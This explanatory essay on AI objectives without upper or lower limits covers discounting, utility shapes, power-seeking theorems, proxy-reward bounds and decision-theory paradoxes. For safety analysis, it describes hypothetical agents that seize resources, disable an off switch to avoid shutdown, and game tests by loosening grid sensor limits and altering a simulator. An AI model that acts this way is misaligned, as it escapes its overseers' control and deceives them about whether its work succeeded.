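# AI agents whose rewards or resource goals have no upper or lower limit

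## What does it mean for an objective to have no limit?

An AI agent's objective is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the agent acts to make that number high. Some objectives have a maximum. A chess program that earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss can never score more than 1 in a game. A trading program that earns a point for each dollar of profit can, in theory, always gain another point, and it can also keep losing them. Open-ended objectives like this interest researchers in AI safety, economics and decision theory because an agent that always gains by going further has no reason within its objective to stop. But "no limit" can mean several things, and people can easily confuse them when they argue about such objectives.

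### The basic terms

An agent might manage the stock of a spare part in a warehouse. Each day it reads the stock level and the day's orders and decides how many units to buy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary for this setup. The agent is the decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with, here the warehouse, the suppliers and the customers. A policy is a rule that takes the current state of the environment and gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number that measures how desirable the action was in that state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, often with later rewards counted for less. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase its expected return.

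The expected value of an uncertain number is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of 10 or 30 units has an expected value of 20 units.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, uses utility instead of reward. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The designers of the training set-up determine the reward an agent receives at each step, while utility describes the agent's preferences among whole outcomes. An agent's utility can be equal to its return, but it doesn't have to be.

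The warehouse's owner wants to serve customers promptly at low cost. That is hard to measure every day, so a designer might reward the agent for the number of units in stock. The stock count is then a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim. Up to about a hundred units, more stock might mean fewer customers turned away. At ten thousand, the aisles would be full of parts that nobody will order, but adding more would still increase the agent's reward.

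### Bounded and unbounded

An objective is bounded above if there is some number that no possible outcome exceeds. It is unbounded above if, for any number, some possible outcome scores higher. Similarly, an objective is bounded below if there is some number that no possible outcome falls below, and unbounded below if there isn't. The chess program's objective is bounded on both sides, and the trader's is bounded on neither. If a robot loses a point for every step it spends in a maze, its objective is bounded above, because escaping takes some minimum number of steps, but unbounded below, because it can always take longer.

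An objective can be unbounded even if every stock level, and every score based on it, is a finite number, because there is no highest possible score. This is enough to cause theoretical problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory characterises all rational preferences.

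### A limit per step and a limit on the total

Suppose the designer caps the warehouse agent's reward at 1 per day. This limits the reward for any one day, but not the total over an endless run. An agent that collects 1 every day has a total of 100 after 100 days and 10,000 after 10,000 days, and its total will eventually pass any fixed number.

Discounting changes this. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and defines the return as

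G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so that with γ = 0.99 each day's reward counts for 1% less than the reward of the day before. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed S = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …. Multiplying S by 0.99 gives the same series without its leading 1, so S − 0.99S = 1, and S = 100. In general the cap is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which makes it 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Most of it comes early. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred days supply 63 of the possible 100 points and the first five hundred supply more than 99.

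The limit on total reward depends on both the discount factor γ and the daily cap. Suppose γ stays at 0.99, but there is no daily cap, the agent receives one point per unit held each day, and its stock grows by 2% a day. Each day's discounted reward is then 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the previous day's, so the total grows without limit.

Knowing that the run will end does not by itself limit the total. A run of exactly 365 days at 1 point a day caps the undiscounted total at 365. But if the run ends at some unknown time, and could always have lasted one day more, then every run has a finite total but no number is greater than all the possible totals. Farahmand points out that tasks which go on forever are an idealisation, since nothing in the real world does. A real warehouse agent's total will therefore be finite, but under the undiscounted objective another day's reward counts for just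 as much however large the total already is.

Designers can often choose whether the return for a task has a limit. In a standard reinforcement learning exercise, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. If the agent gets +1 for every step the pole stays up, without discounting, a perfect controller earns an infinite return. If it gets −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, with discounting, and the run ends at the fall, the return lies between −1 and 0. In both versions the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as it can.

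### Limits in the world, and satiation

If a warehouse holds 5,000 units, an agent that earns a point per unit cannot score above 5,000 there, but the building sets that limit, not the objective. If the agent can rent a second building of the same size, the limit rises to 10,000, and the agent gains by renting it. One environment in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026), a set of tests for language models, shows this difference clearly. The model adds to two running totals, and each further unit earns less than the last but always more than zero. A hard rule allows at most 10 units per step across both totals, and a run lasts 100 steps, so no run can add more than 1,000 units, even though the objectives themselves have no upper limit. The imaginary paperclip-making AI in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) is an extreme case, because it values resources linearly and is limited only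 by the size of the universe.

An agent is satiated when more of a quantity adds little or nothing to its reward or utility. A limit on reward does not guarantee satiation. An agent limited to 1 point per day can still earn another point tomorrow, and an agent with 12 points can still earn many more under a ceiling of a billion.

In another *BioBlue* environment, too much of a quantity is harmful, but total reward has no limit. The model has to keep the quantity's level near a target, as a body keeps its temperature. Each unit it consumes earns 1 point and raises the level by 1. When the level is more than 10 units off target in either direction, the model loses 10 points for each unit of deviation. Random changes between −5 and +3 also lower the level by one unit per step on average. A model that holds the level steady therefore consumes about one unit and earns about one point per step,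 so its total reward keeps growing for as long as the run lasts.

### Five objectives over the same stock

The table compares five forms the warehouse agent's objective could take. Each is a utility function of n, the number of units in stock at the end of the year. The last column gives the expected utility of a gamble with an even chance of ending with 10 units or 10,000. The agent takes the gamble over a certain 100 units if the gamble's expected utility is higher than the utility in the column for 100.

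| Objective | Formula | 10 units | 100 units | 10,000 units | Ceiling | Even chance of 10 or 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | none | 5,005 |
| Logarithmic | log₁₀ n | 1 | 2 | 4 | none | 2.5 |
| CARA | 1 − exp(−0.01n) | 0.095 | 0.632 | just under 1 | 1, never quite reached | 0.548 |
| Threshold | 1 if n ≥ 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, from 100 units up | 0.5 |
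| Homeostatic | −\|n − 100\| | −90 | 0 | −9,900 | 0, at exactly 100 units | −4,995 |

The linear and logarithmic agents gamble. The other three take the hundred units.

The logarithm has no upper limit, though people tend to assume it does because its returns diminish so steeply. With a base-10 logarithm, the eleventh unit of a resource adds about 0.04 and the ten-thousand-and-first about 0.00004. But each tenfold increase in stock still adds one point, and in principle the stock can always grow tenfold again. Daniel Bernoulli applied diminishing returns to money in 1738, arguing that each further coin is worth less to a person as the person gets richer. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats his example that a rich man, but not a pauper, would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000.

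If the choice is between a certain 100 units and a gamble with an even chance of 10 units or a larger prize, the logarithmic agent gambles only when the prize exceeds 1,000 units. If the chance of winning is only 1%, the prize has to exceed 10¹⁰¹ units, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so in this case the world imposes a limit that the objective lacks. The CARA agent refuses the even-chance gamble however large the prize is, because it would need a prize with a utility of about 1.17, and its utility never exceeds 1.

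Forethought proposes constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as a safety measure for AI systems, and uses the same coefficient of 0.01 as a running example. It also considers a coefficient of 0.000001. An agent with that coefficient would take the gamble in the table, because its curve is almost a straight line for stocks of this size. The curve still has a ceiling, but it is so far off that it has almost no effect on choices made near the bottom.

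The threshold and homeostatic agents both prefer 100 units to 10, but they differ on amounts above 100. The threshold agent values 10,000 units exactly as much as 100, so its objective gives it no reason to acquire or avoid the surplus. The homeostatic agent rates the surplus as far worse than running short.

Whether an objective has an upper limit also doesn't determine whether it has a lower one. The homeostatic objective has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, because the stock can overshoot by any amount. The logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, which is why designers often add one to the quantity first. CARA stays between 0 and 1 only if the quantity cannot go negative. Money can go negative, and at a debt of 1,000 the formula in the table gives about −22,000.

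### Why only the shape matters

Multiplying an agent's utility function by any positive constant, or adding any constant to it, does not change the agent's choices. The figures in a column of the table therefore do not show that the linear agent cares 2,500 times as much about 10,000 units as the logarithmic one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show that different utility scales can describe the same preferences. A traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one. Replacing every utility u with au + b changes every expected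 utility E to aE + b, so when a is positive, the same option still has the highest expected utility.

The CARA agent's ceiling could therefore be rescaled from 1 to a million without changing any of its choices. Whether an objective is bounded does not depend on how large its numbers are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose take their logarithms to base 1.01, which multiplies the values in the table's second row by about 231 but does not by itself change the logarithmic agent's preferences. To preserve preferences, the multiplier must apply to the whole utility. *BioBlue* also penalises the model for letting the two totals drift apart, so scaling the logarithms without scaling that penalty would change the trade-off between the logarithms and the penalty. Adding a constant to the reward for every step is a different operation, and it can change behaviour when the agent is able to end the run.

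Changing the shape of a utility function can change an agent's choices even when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. In the umbrella example in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 60%, and a walker assigns utility 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home. The linear, logarithmic and CARA agents likewise all rank more stock above less but differ in how they treat risk. Multiplying the linear objective by a constant or adding one cannot turn it into the CARA objective. A designer who compresses an unbounded score to fit under a ceiling has therefore given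 the agent a new objective.

An agent's behaviour depends on how it uses its utility function as well as on the function's shape. A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, even if its utility is capped. If 100 units give the maximum utility, it will still prefer a 99.9% chance of having them to a 99% chance. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. In an example from *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), an agent with utility linear in paperclips and a target of 9 meets that target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten.

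## Does a ceiling on utility stop an agent from acquiring more?

An agent whose goal is to make paperclips needs wire and electricity, and money to buy both. If its utility rises with every paperclip, it always has a use for more of these resources. Several researchers have based a general argument about AI and resources on this observation. Putting a ceiling on the agent's utility, for example by asking for a hundred paperclips instead of as many as possible, reduces what it can gain from further resources, but usually not to zero. A ceiling may not help at all if the objective was badly chosen.

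### Why an open-ended goal calls for resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, partly because they will try to acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the same idea, and his imaginary AI that maximises the number of paperclips became a famous example. For an agent with an open-ended goal, the argument has four premises:

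1. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility rises without limit in some quantity, such as the number of paperclips.
3. It can turn matter, energy, computing power or money into more of that quantity.
4. It can get more of these resources in some way that costs it less utility than the resources will bring.

The agent will therefore acquire the resources. Because its utility has no ceiling, the same reasoning applies however much it already has, as long as it can find resources that add more utility than it loses by acquiring them.

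The assumption that the agent maximises expected utility comes from economics. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defends it by pointing out that other agents can exploit anyone who chooses differently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expects that an AI able to rewrite itself will find and remove such flaws.

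The fourth premise depends on what the agent counts as a cost. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose utility depends only on winning games against good players. It would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and its utility function has no penalty for robbing a bank to get it. Omohundro proposes adding terms to the utility function that give weight to other people's interests, and backing them up with laws and enforcement.

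Bostrom expects better technology to reduce what an agent must spend to acquire resources. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, it can gradually reach a large part of the universe after a single launch. Discounting need not change this. It would shrink both the gains from a probe launched in 100 million years and the resources spent on it to almost nothing in today's terms, so an agent that will find the launch worthwhile then has no reason to rule it out now. Bostrom also says that expansion may not be worth the expense if an agent lacks inexpensive technology, or if equally powerful competitors have already taken what is available.

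Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that showing something would be useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue power may also want only a modest amount. Thorstad argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that an agent would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. This is a good objection to applying the instrumental convergence argument to every intelligent agent, but it has less force against the paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips.

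### A hundred paperclips and no more

Suppose an agent has the same threshold objective as the warehouse, but for paperclips. Its utility is 1 if at least 100 exist and 0 otherwise. It makes 100 and counts them, but it may have miscounted, some may be faulty, or somebody may take a few. If the chance of a shortfall is 1 in 1,000, the agent's expected utility is 0.999. Checking the paperclips again and guarding them better could cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 and raise expected utility to 0.9999. A maximiser will act to gain that extra 0.0009 unless acting has a larger downside.

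Another round of checks might cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, for a gain of 0.00009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. It would keep testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. In his later book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general pattern infrastructure profusion. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 12* describes this as an AI diverting most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense.

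The ceiling does make the agent more cautious, as it did with the gamble over warehouse stock. The agent will not take a 99% chance of seizing every factory on Earth if failure would mean losing the paperclips it has, because 0.99 is less than 0.999.

This caution depends on the goal being nearly secure already. If people plan to switch the machine off halfway through the job, the capped agent might have only a 40% chance of reaching 100. A plan to stop them that works 90% of the time would then raise its expected utility from 0.4 to 0.9. An article in Scientific American gives a similar example, in which a robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch.

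A penalty on effort or resource use can make the capped agent stop. Suppose it loses 0.00001 of utility for each unit of energy it uses, and each round of checks takes 50 units, for a loss of 0.0005. The first round gains 0.0009, so the agent carries it out. The next would gain only 0.00009, so the agent stops. Since further checks could never gain it more than 0.001 in total, it would not use more than 100 units on them under any plan. The same penalty would not stop an agent whose utility is linear in paperclips. If each paperclip adds 1 to its utility and takes one unit of energy to make, the agent still gains 0.99999 from each one. A designer would have to make the penalty rise steeply with energy use to stop that agent.

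The penalty also has to cover everything the designer wants the agent to use sparingly. An agent penalized only for the energy on its own meter has a reason to use someone else's energy. Risk can also discourage an agent from doing more, even without an explicit penalty. After many recounts, the chance of a remaining error may be smaller than the chance that a big new project goes wrong, perhaps because it provokes people to intervene.

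A deadline helps too. If the goal is to have 100 paperclips at noon today, nothing the agent does after noon can affect whether it succeeded. Until noon, it has the same reasons to check and guard the paperclips as it would without a deadline.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turn part of Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal case into mathematics. They study agents in Markov decision processes, which are environments with finite lists of states and actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. They prove results about which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, where a reward function assigns a number to each state.

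There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a definition. Turner and colleagues start with one reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say one action is optimal at least as often as another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

Suppose an agent can stay forever in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. A designer assigns the states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run goes to the state worth 4, so it ends up switched off in 6 of the orders and stays on in the other 18.

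Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The first holds at any discount factor. Suppose the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can reach those states only through the two actions. Then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. The second result is that agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the part of the environment with more states, or cycles of states, where they can remain. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a live player can still reach thousands of these states or cycles. For most reward functions on the game's states, the best policy therefore avoids immediate death.

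They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for the current state s, and V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get from s. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state. If the reward for each state is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

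The theorems already apply to agents with a ceiling on their reward at each step, because every reward function over a finite number of states has a highest value. Lowering that ceiling can change in how many arrangements the agent avoids the off state. If the designer in the four-place example caps rewards at 3, the values become 1, 2, 3 and 3. The agent then strictly prefers to avoid the off state in 12 of the 24 arrangements, down from 18. In the other 12, it is indifferent between the off state and another place worth 3, so it no longer strictly prefers to be off in any arrangement. If the cap is 1, the agent is indifferent among all four places.

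The theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex tasks, and that most real tasks hide part of the environment from the agent. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents accumulate resources at others' expense. They also note that designers choose rewards on purpose, so some arrangements of rewards are much more likely than others. A later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned policies.

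Thorstad mainly challenges the use of counting reward arrangements to predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the four-place example, replacing the off state with seven Dreamland states would make ten places to stay, and the highest of ten different rewards would fall in Dreamland in 70% of arrangements. If counting arrangements predicts behaviour, designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all seven states as much the same as being off, counting arrangements is little help in predicting what agents will do. The theorems are true either way, but they can't be used to predict behaviour without evidence that training produces something like a random arrangement of rewards.

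### A bounded true reward and a badly chosen proxy

The capped paperclip agent has exactly the objective its designer wrote down, but what a designer wants is usually more complicated than anything they can write down. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how bad the results of this mismatch can be when what the designer wants has both an upper and a lower limit.

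Marklund and colleagues model an outcome as a whole history of what happens. The designer's true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't know the true reward and works with a proxy, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment fully and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

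They define a catastrophe by comparing two ways of acting in ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, and will probably fall over and lie on the floor. The best expected true reward from an uninformed policy like this is the *contemporary value*, V₀. A superintelligent robot that knows its environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward from optimising an uninformed reward function is the *primordial value*, V̄, and the standard deviation of the true reward in that case is σ̄.

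Marklund and colleagues consider situations where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above them. They set a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, and call performance below it catastrophic. The capable agent's performance is therefore catastrophic if it is much worse than that of the robot on the floor, even if it is far above −1.

Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum amount of information that the proxy must carry if the agent is to reach the threshold:

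I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. If a designer builds the proxy from a fixed-length message, the message must be at least that many bits long.

The first factor on the right depends on attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. The second factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions belong to two biased coins, with chances of heads a = V† and b = V̄ + σ̄/2, and

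D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This factor grows with the number of bits needed to specify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to specify, because the agent needs alternatives if the first is impossible.

### The toy case

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a toy case, shown here with made-up figures. Each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe, which gives it a true reward of 1. Otherwise its true reward is 0. Each outcome has a 1 in a million chance of being attainable, and each policy has a 9 in 10 chance of being safe. The first safe policy leads to the first attainable safe outcome, the second to the second, and so on. Unsafe policies lead to attainable unsafe outcomes in the same way. A policy picked blindly is therefore safe 90% of the time, but an agent that optimises an arbitrary proxy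 picks an outcome instead of a policy, so it is safe 0.1% of the time.

Suppose all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy without knowing which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. For that choice to be safe half the time, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in about half of the groups. The divergence between a chance of 1 in 2 and a chance of 1 in 1,000 is about 4 bits, so over a million groups the proxy must contain at least about 4 million bits of information about the true reward.

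That is only half a megabyte, which is practical to specify. The theorem shows that specifying a safe proxy is impractical only if outcomes are much harder to attain, or safe ones much rarer, than in this example. Marklund and colleagues argue that they are. They describe a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list. Their rough guess for this imagined system is that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

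The gap between blind policies and arbitrary goals is also an assumption of the toy case, which sets policies to be safe more often than outcomes. The example of the robot on the floor makes such a gap plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that real environments have one.

### What the theorem assumes about human wishes

Theorem 1 requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent and to follow the same probability distribution, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives the agent no information about any other. Human wishes don't fit this assumption, since even a short one like "Nobody should die" rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. The theorem also requires the true reward to be independent of what is attainable.

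Marklund and colleagues relax the first requirement in Theorem 2. They divide outcomes into known groups, called cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this often changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so if one outcome in a cell is unattainable, the rest probably are too.

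How much this helps depends on the size of the cells. If a few broad cells covered everything that people care about, a capable agent could almost always reach at least one of them. Then 1/p would be close to 1, and the bound would fall to a few bits. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work, which is probably the most important gap between their theorem and real AI systems.

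### Limited capability

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns less capable agents. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from that starting distribution, so a small λ means weak optimisation. The theorem assumes finite sets of outcomes and policies, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under these assumptions, for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ let the agent do better than V₀.

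The proxy in the proof is a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. At λ = 0 the agent gets exactly V₀, and its expected true reward starts to rise as λ increases. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It gives no way to find them, and the improvement over V₀ may be tiny.

All three theorems concern a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could instead let the agent keep learning what people want while it acts and ask when it is unsure.

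### Would capping the proxy help?

Marklund and colleagues do not analyse a cap on the proxy, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose a designer replaces every proxy reward above some level with that level. Anyone can compute the capped proxy from the original, so the capped proxy cannot carry more information about the true reward than the original does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that Marklund and colleagues use in their proof. If the original proxy has too few bits to meet the bound, so does the capped one. A designer could use knowledge of the true reward to choose the cap, but a choice among 1,000 levels adds at most 10 bits.

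Marklund and colleagues also assume that every proxy has a highest-ranked outcome. Their theorem is therefore already about objectives with a maximum.

A cap could still affect the agent's choice by creating ties. If many outcomes reach the cap, the agent needs a rule for choosing among policies with equal expected proxy reward. In the paper, the agent goes through a fixed list of outcome distributions and takes the first available one with the maximum score. The list contains no information about what the designer wants. If the cap in the toy case is so low that every outcome reaches it, an agent using this rule aims at an arbitrary attainable outcome and is safe 0.1% of the time. An agent that instead took the first policy from a list of policies would be safe 90% of the time. The theorem does not cover this second agent because the proof depends on the paper's tie-breaking rule.

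A cap might therefore help an agent that falls back on ordinary behaviour when nothing scores higher, but only if ordinary behaviour is as likely to reach the cap as extreme behaviour is. For the agent with 100 paperclips, the two never tied, because 0.9999 is more than 0.999. Decision rules that accept less than the maximum, such as satisficers and quantilizers, do not depend on exact ties.

### Are real AI systems maximisers?

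Every argument so far describes an agent that maximises something, and many critics doubt that real systems do. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models have no goals of their own. Living things must maintain themselves or die, and evolution has given them drives to do so, whereas a language model produces text for others and takes its goals from users' prompts. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because the number of possible outcomes grows too fast as more variables interact.

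The point about computation applies to an AI that calculates the value of every possible future. It applies less to an agent with a simple objective, because a program can estimate that a second factory will make more paperclips without evaluating everything else the factory might change. Prompts can also set goals with no ceiling, such as when a user asks an agent to make as much money as possible.

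Omohundro answers such critics by arguing that self-improving systems will become maximisers to avoid being exploited. But Bostrom notes in his own paper that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to bet against them, and that fixing every inconsistency takes effort. The pressure towards perfect consistency may therefore be weak.

Thorstad adds that language models understand moral limits on their instructions. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence about what the model understands, but a short conversation is a weak test of what an agent would do over a long task with real resources.

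Marklund and colleagues accept that their theorems do not directly describe today's usual practice, in which a company trains a model for a limited time and then deploys it with its parameters frozen. A frozen model does not explicitly optimise a reward, but it may behave as if it did. They leave open the question of when such a model is safe.

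## Can an agent with unbounded utility choose consistently?

The argument so far has assumed that an agent can calculate each option's expected utility and choose the highest. An agent with no ceiling on its utility may be unable to do that, because some gambles have infinite expected utility and others have an undefined one. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proved that unbounded utility conflicts with several other things people expect of a rational agent. Every way of avoiding these conflicts, including accepting a ceiling, requires giving something up.

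### The St Petersburg gamble

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss n, the casino pays 2ⁿ dollars. The chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds exactly $1 to the expected prize:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payout of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, so an agent that values dollars linearly would pay any finite sum for a ticket, even though half of all tickets pay $2. Bernoulli published this puzzle in the same 1738 paper as his argument for diminishing returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* repeats Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

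A limit on the prize makes the ticket's expected value finite. If the casino can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars, about a billion, the first 30 tosses still add $1 each. The remaining 2⁻³⁰ chance of winning the top prize adds another $1, so the ticket is worth $31. If the casino had a thousand times as much money, the ticket would be worth about $41.

Diminishing returns solve only this version of the puzzle. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, the ticket has an expected utility of 2, the same as $4 for certain. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so a casino can bring the problem back by paying $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, squaring the prize each time. The same method works for any utility function that is unbounded above, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

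Expected value cannot rank options when it is infinite for all of them. Adding a dollar to every prize in the St Petersburg gamble makes a ticket better however the coin lands, but the ticket's expected value is infinite with or without the extra dollar. A one-in-a-trillion chance of getting a ticket also has infinite expected value. So if an agent thinks that every action leaves some chance of a St Petersburg gamble later, all its actions tie. If the player instead has to pay 2ⁿ dollars whenever n is even, the sum for the expected value becomes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge, so the gamble has no expected value.

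### Pascal's mugging

A single finite prize can also cause trouble if it is large enough. Suppose a stranger asks a paperclip maximiser for 5 paperclips and promises 10³⁰ in return tomorrow. If the agent's utility is linear in paperclips, it should hand them over unless it puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth below 5 in 10³⁰. If it refuses, the stranger can promise more paperclips.

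The agent is safe only if the probability it gives a promise falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows. That probability probably won't fall fast enough if the agent considers simpler claims more likely, because some enormous numbers are very simple to describe. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s. A short program can define this number, so the agent would give a claim about it a probability far higher than one in 3↑↑↑3.

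This problem is called Pascal's mugging. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, describes it with a threat instead of a promise, but the arithmetic is the same. The problem can also arise without a mugger. A paperclip maximiser choosing between two wire suppliers might ignore price and quality and pick whichever seems very slightly more likely to lead somehow to 3↑↑↑3 paperclips.

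A ceiling on utility helps if it is low enough. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and losing 5 paperclips lowers it by 0.001, the agent won't give up 5 paperclips for any promise that it thinks has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. But an agent whose utility is linear up to a ceiling of 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips would still give up 5 for a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ that it thinks has a 1 in 10⁹⁹ chance of being true. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* points out that a bound of practical size looks like insensitivity to scale, while an astronomically high one is in practice no different from having none.

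### Savage's axioms imply a ceiling

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived expected utility from preferences alone, without assuming that the agent already has probabilities or utilities. The agent ranks acts, and an act is a rule that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. Roughly, Savage's seven axioms are:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
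2. When it compares two acts, only the states in which their outcomes differ matter.
3. Its ranking of outcomes does not change when it learns which event has happened.
4. Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. It prefers some outcome to some other.
6. If it prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many pieces so small that changing the outcome on any one piece would not reverse the preference.
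7. If it likes an act at least as much as every outcome a second act could produce, it likes the first act at least as much as the second. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) gives a modern statement of Savage's theorem. An agent satisfies Savage's axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility for some unique probability measure and some bounded utility function. Savage did not foresee that his axioms require utility to be bounded. He and Peter Fishburn discovered this later, as Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*.

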